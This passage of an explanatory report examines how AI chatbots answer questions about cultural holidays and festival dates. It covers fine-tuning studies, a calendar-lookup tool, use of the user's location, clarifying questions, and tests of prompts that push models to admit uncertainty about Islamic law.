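Neither set of cultural examples reliably improved the models. Only the language and grammar questions, which the researchers included as a control, improved all four. The researchers suggest that weak Arabic held the models back more than a lack of cultural knowledge did.

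Attia and colleagues report separate holiday results only for models trained on proverbs and poetry. Across all models and repeated runs, answers to holiday questions improved 40 times and got worse 46 times. Answers about celebrations such as Ramadan were among the most improved, while answers about independence dates were among those that got worse. The same question can be counted several times in these totals, so the totals are weak evidence of any real change.

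Other studies of extra training have had mixed results. In *Fluent but Foreign*, training on Indian-language data mostly failed to improve knowledge of Indian culture. The most accurate Indian model, sarvam-m-24B, did worse than the model it was built from on both Indian and American questions. By contrast, *CultureVLM* (2025) reports large gains for models that answer questions about pictures, even with a small part of the training data. This may be because its training examples closely resembled the test questions, whereas general text in a language may contain few of the facts needed for a test.

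A model trained on a small cultural dataset can also learn the examples too narrowly and get worse at unrelated tasks. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) adds cultural markers to a larger, more general training set to reduce this risk.

Even successful training on holidays soon becomes outdated. A model that had learned Ukraine's public holidays perfectly in June 2023 would have had three dates wrong two months later.

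### Looking dates up

Calendar software has produced the largest measured improvement in dates. The researchers behind *SPAN* gave GPT-4o a function that converts a date or festival between six calendars. With it, GPT-4o answers the question about the Mid-Autumn Festival five years after the Chinese year 2020 in three steps:

1. It reads the question, a description of the function and a few worked examples. It then writes a short program that adds 5 to 2020 and requests the Mid-Autumn Festival in the Chinese year 2025.
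2. A code interpreter runs the program. The function returns the festival's date in all six calendars, and the program picks out the Gregorian one, 6 October 2025.
3. GPT-4o receives that date and writes the answer.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the calendar function | 95.31% |
| OpenAI o1, reasoning at length without the function | 59.29% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 43.69% |

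Without tools, six models averaged 34.5%. When models used the calendar function, the researchers say, the remaining errors came from programs that failed to run or contained subtle mistakes. The researchers' instructions may have caused some of these errors, because the printed version uses three different names for the setting that specifies the festival.

Web search improved GPT-4o's accuracy on future dates by only 0.68 percentage points. It probably helps more with ordinary questions, because many websites give the expected date of Eid next year, while few give the Hebrew date of Halloween in 2055.

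The same function supplied the answer key, so the 95% score measures how often GPT-4o used the function correctly, not how often its dates matched those that people observed. The function would return the same date for Ramadan 2026 in Riyadh and Cairo, and software can't determine the result of a moon sighting in advance.

A calendar function can't determine which country the user means. A flawless program that used the Chinese calendar for a question in Korean would still put Seollal a day too early in 2027. For a question about "Independence Day", the model has to identify the country before it can calculate a date.

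A chatbot could also look up a country's official list of public holidays. This should reduce both omissions and wrong dates, because the chatbot would no longer rely on its training data for every holiday. None of these experiments tested such a lookup, but a developer could, using the test questions and recall measure described earlier.

### Using the user's location, or asking

Most people won't think to name their country, but a developer can often get it from their IP address, account or phone settings, and could then add a line such as "The user is in Indonesia" to the chatbot's hidden instructions. This should work much like the "I live in Turkey" that Veselovsky and colleagues put before their questions, but none of their tests used real location data, so the gain in an actual app may be smaller.

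For most public holidays, a chatbot needs to know only the user's country, not a precise location. Exceptions include Epiphany on 6 January, which is a public holiday in only three German states. Religious festivals raise a more serious privacy problem, because a stored note that someone fasts during Ramadan or celebrates Christmas on 7 January is a clue to that person's faith. European Union law gives extra protection to data that reveal religious beliefs.

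Location can also be misleading. An Indonesian engineer on a business trip to Osaka might ask about days off at home, but the IP address would indicate Japan. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks about *bayram* (a feast or public holiday) might want to request leave from a German employer for a religious feast that isn't a public holiday in Germany, or find out when relatives in Ankara get several days off for it. People who use a virtual private network (VPN) can appear to be in a country they have never visited.

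Guessing a user's country from their name or tastes is even riskier. Miao and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user called Lucas mentions samba and then asks how many eggs are in a basket. Gemini 3.1 answered "half", but it answered "some" when the conversation named Brazil. This is only one example, but it shows that hints about a country don't always have the same effect as naming it.

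A chatbot can avoid these guesses by asking which country the user means, but this adds a message. Asking every time would be annoying, so its response could depend on the information it already has. The rules below are suggestions that nobody has tested on holiday questions.

| Situation | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The question names a country | Answer for that country |
| Korean question from Seoul | Answer for South Korea and name the country in the answer |
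| Turkish question from Berlin | Ask which country the user means, or give both answers briefly |
| Spanish question with no location | Ask which country the user means |

Naming the country in the answer takes only a few words and lets the user correct a wrong guess. Listing several countries works less well for holidays. When Mor-Lan and colleagues asked in Korean for an international phone code, one model gave the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. Phone codes are short enough to list together, but full holiday lists for four countries would make the one the user wanted hard to find.

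### Developers' guidelines

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's summary of an earlier version, models should "clarify assumptions and uncertain details" when appropriate, which would support asking a Spanish speaker which country they mean. Models should also be objective by default, but they may explore any perspective. For a disputed religious custom, that would favour explaining the main positions over choosing one.

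Most of these guidelines are defaults that developers and users can change. A company that runs a travel app for Koreans could therefore tell the model to assume South Korea unless the user names another country.

OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* sets the broader goal that AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". That goal doesn't specify what to do when those norms conflict, as they can between Copts and Muslims in Cairo or between supporters and opponents of Australia Day.

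OpenAI's guidelines describe intended behaviour, so only a test can show how often its models ask about the country or give the local answer.

### Admitting uncertainty

Some questions have no certain answer yet, and models lack the information to answer others. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers would acknowledge this when the questions were about Islamic law. Their FiqhQA test has 120 questions on subjects such as prayer, fasting and pilgrimage. Each question has an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools of law, in both Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

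GPT-4o, the most accurate of the six models, gave fully correct answers 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic. In English it did best on the Hanafi school (56%) and worst on the Maliki school (37%), perhaps because the web has more Hanafi material. A Moroccan asking about the duties of a feast would usually need the Maliki answer.

The researchers then used 48 of the pairs in each language to test two warnings. Both told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, and threatened it with jail for mistakes. The stronger one added that the researcher would go to prison too.

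| Model, language and warning | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Arabic, milder | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English, milder | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, English, milder | 0% | 56% | 45% |
| Fanar, English, stronger | 4% | 42% | 54% |

The published figures are approximate (one row adds up to 105%), but the effect of a warning clearly depended on the model and the language. In English, Fanar answered "I don't know" 25% of the time after the milder warning but only 4% after the stronger one. GPT-4o still answered 30% of the Arabic questions wrong after the stronger warning.

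Without a warning, Gemini's Arabic answers on the full test were fully correct 26% of the time, partly correct 51% and wrong 23%. The milder warning removed almost all the wrong answers, but also most of the useful ones.

FiqhQA covers religious rulings rather than festival dates, and dates allow a better kind of caution. "I don't know" would be a poor reply to "When is Eid next year?", because astronomers can predict the date to within a day or so. In December 2026, a good answer might be:

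> Eid al-Fitr should fall on 9 or 10 March 2027, and Eid al-Adha on 16 or 17 May. These are forecasts, because many countries wait for someone to see the new moon. They usually confirm Eid al-Fitr the evening before and Eid al-Adha about ten days ahead, and neighbouring countries can differ by a day. Public holidays may start earlier and last several days. Which country do you need the dates for?

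The answer covers both feasts because "Eid" could mean either. It gives the dates before asking about the country, so someone who only needs rough dates to book a flight doesn't have to reply. If the same person asks again on the evening of 9 March, the chatbot should look up the local announcement instead of repeating the forecast.
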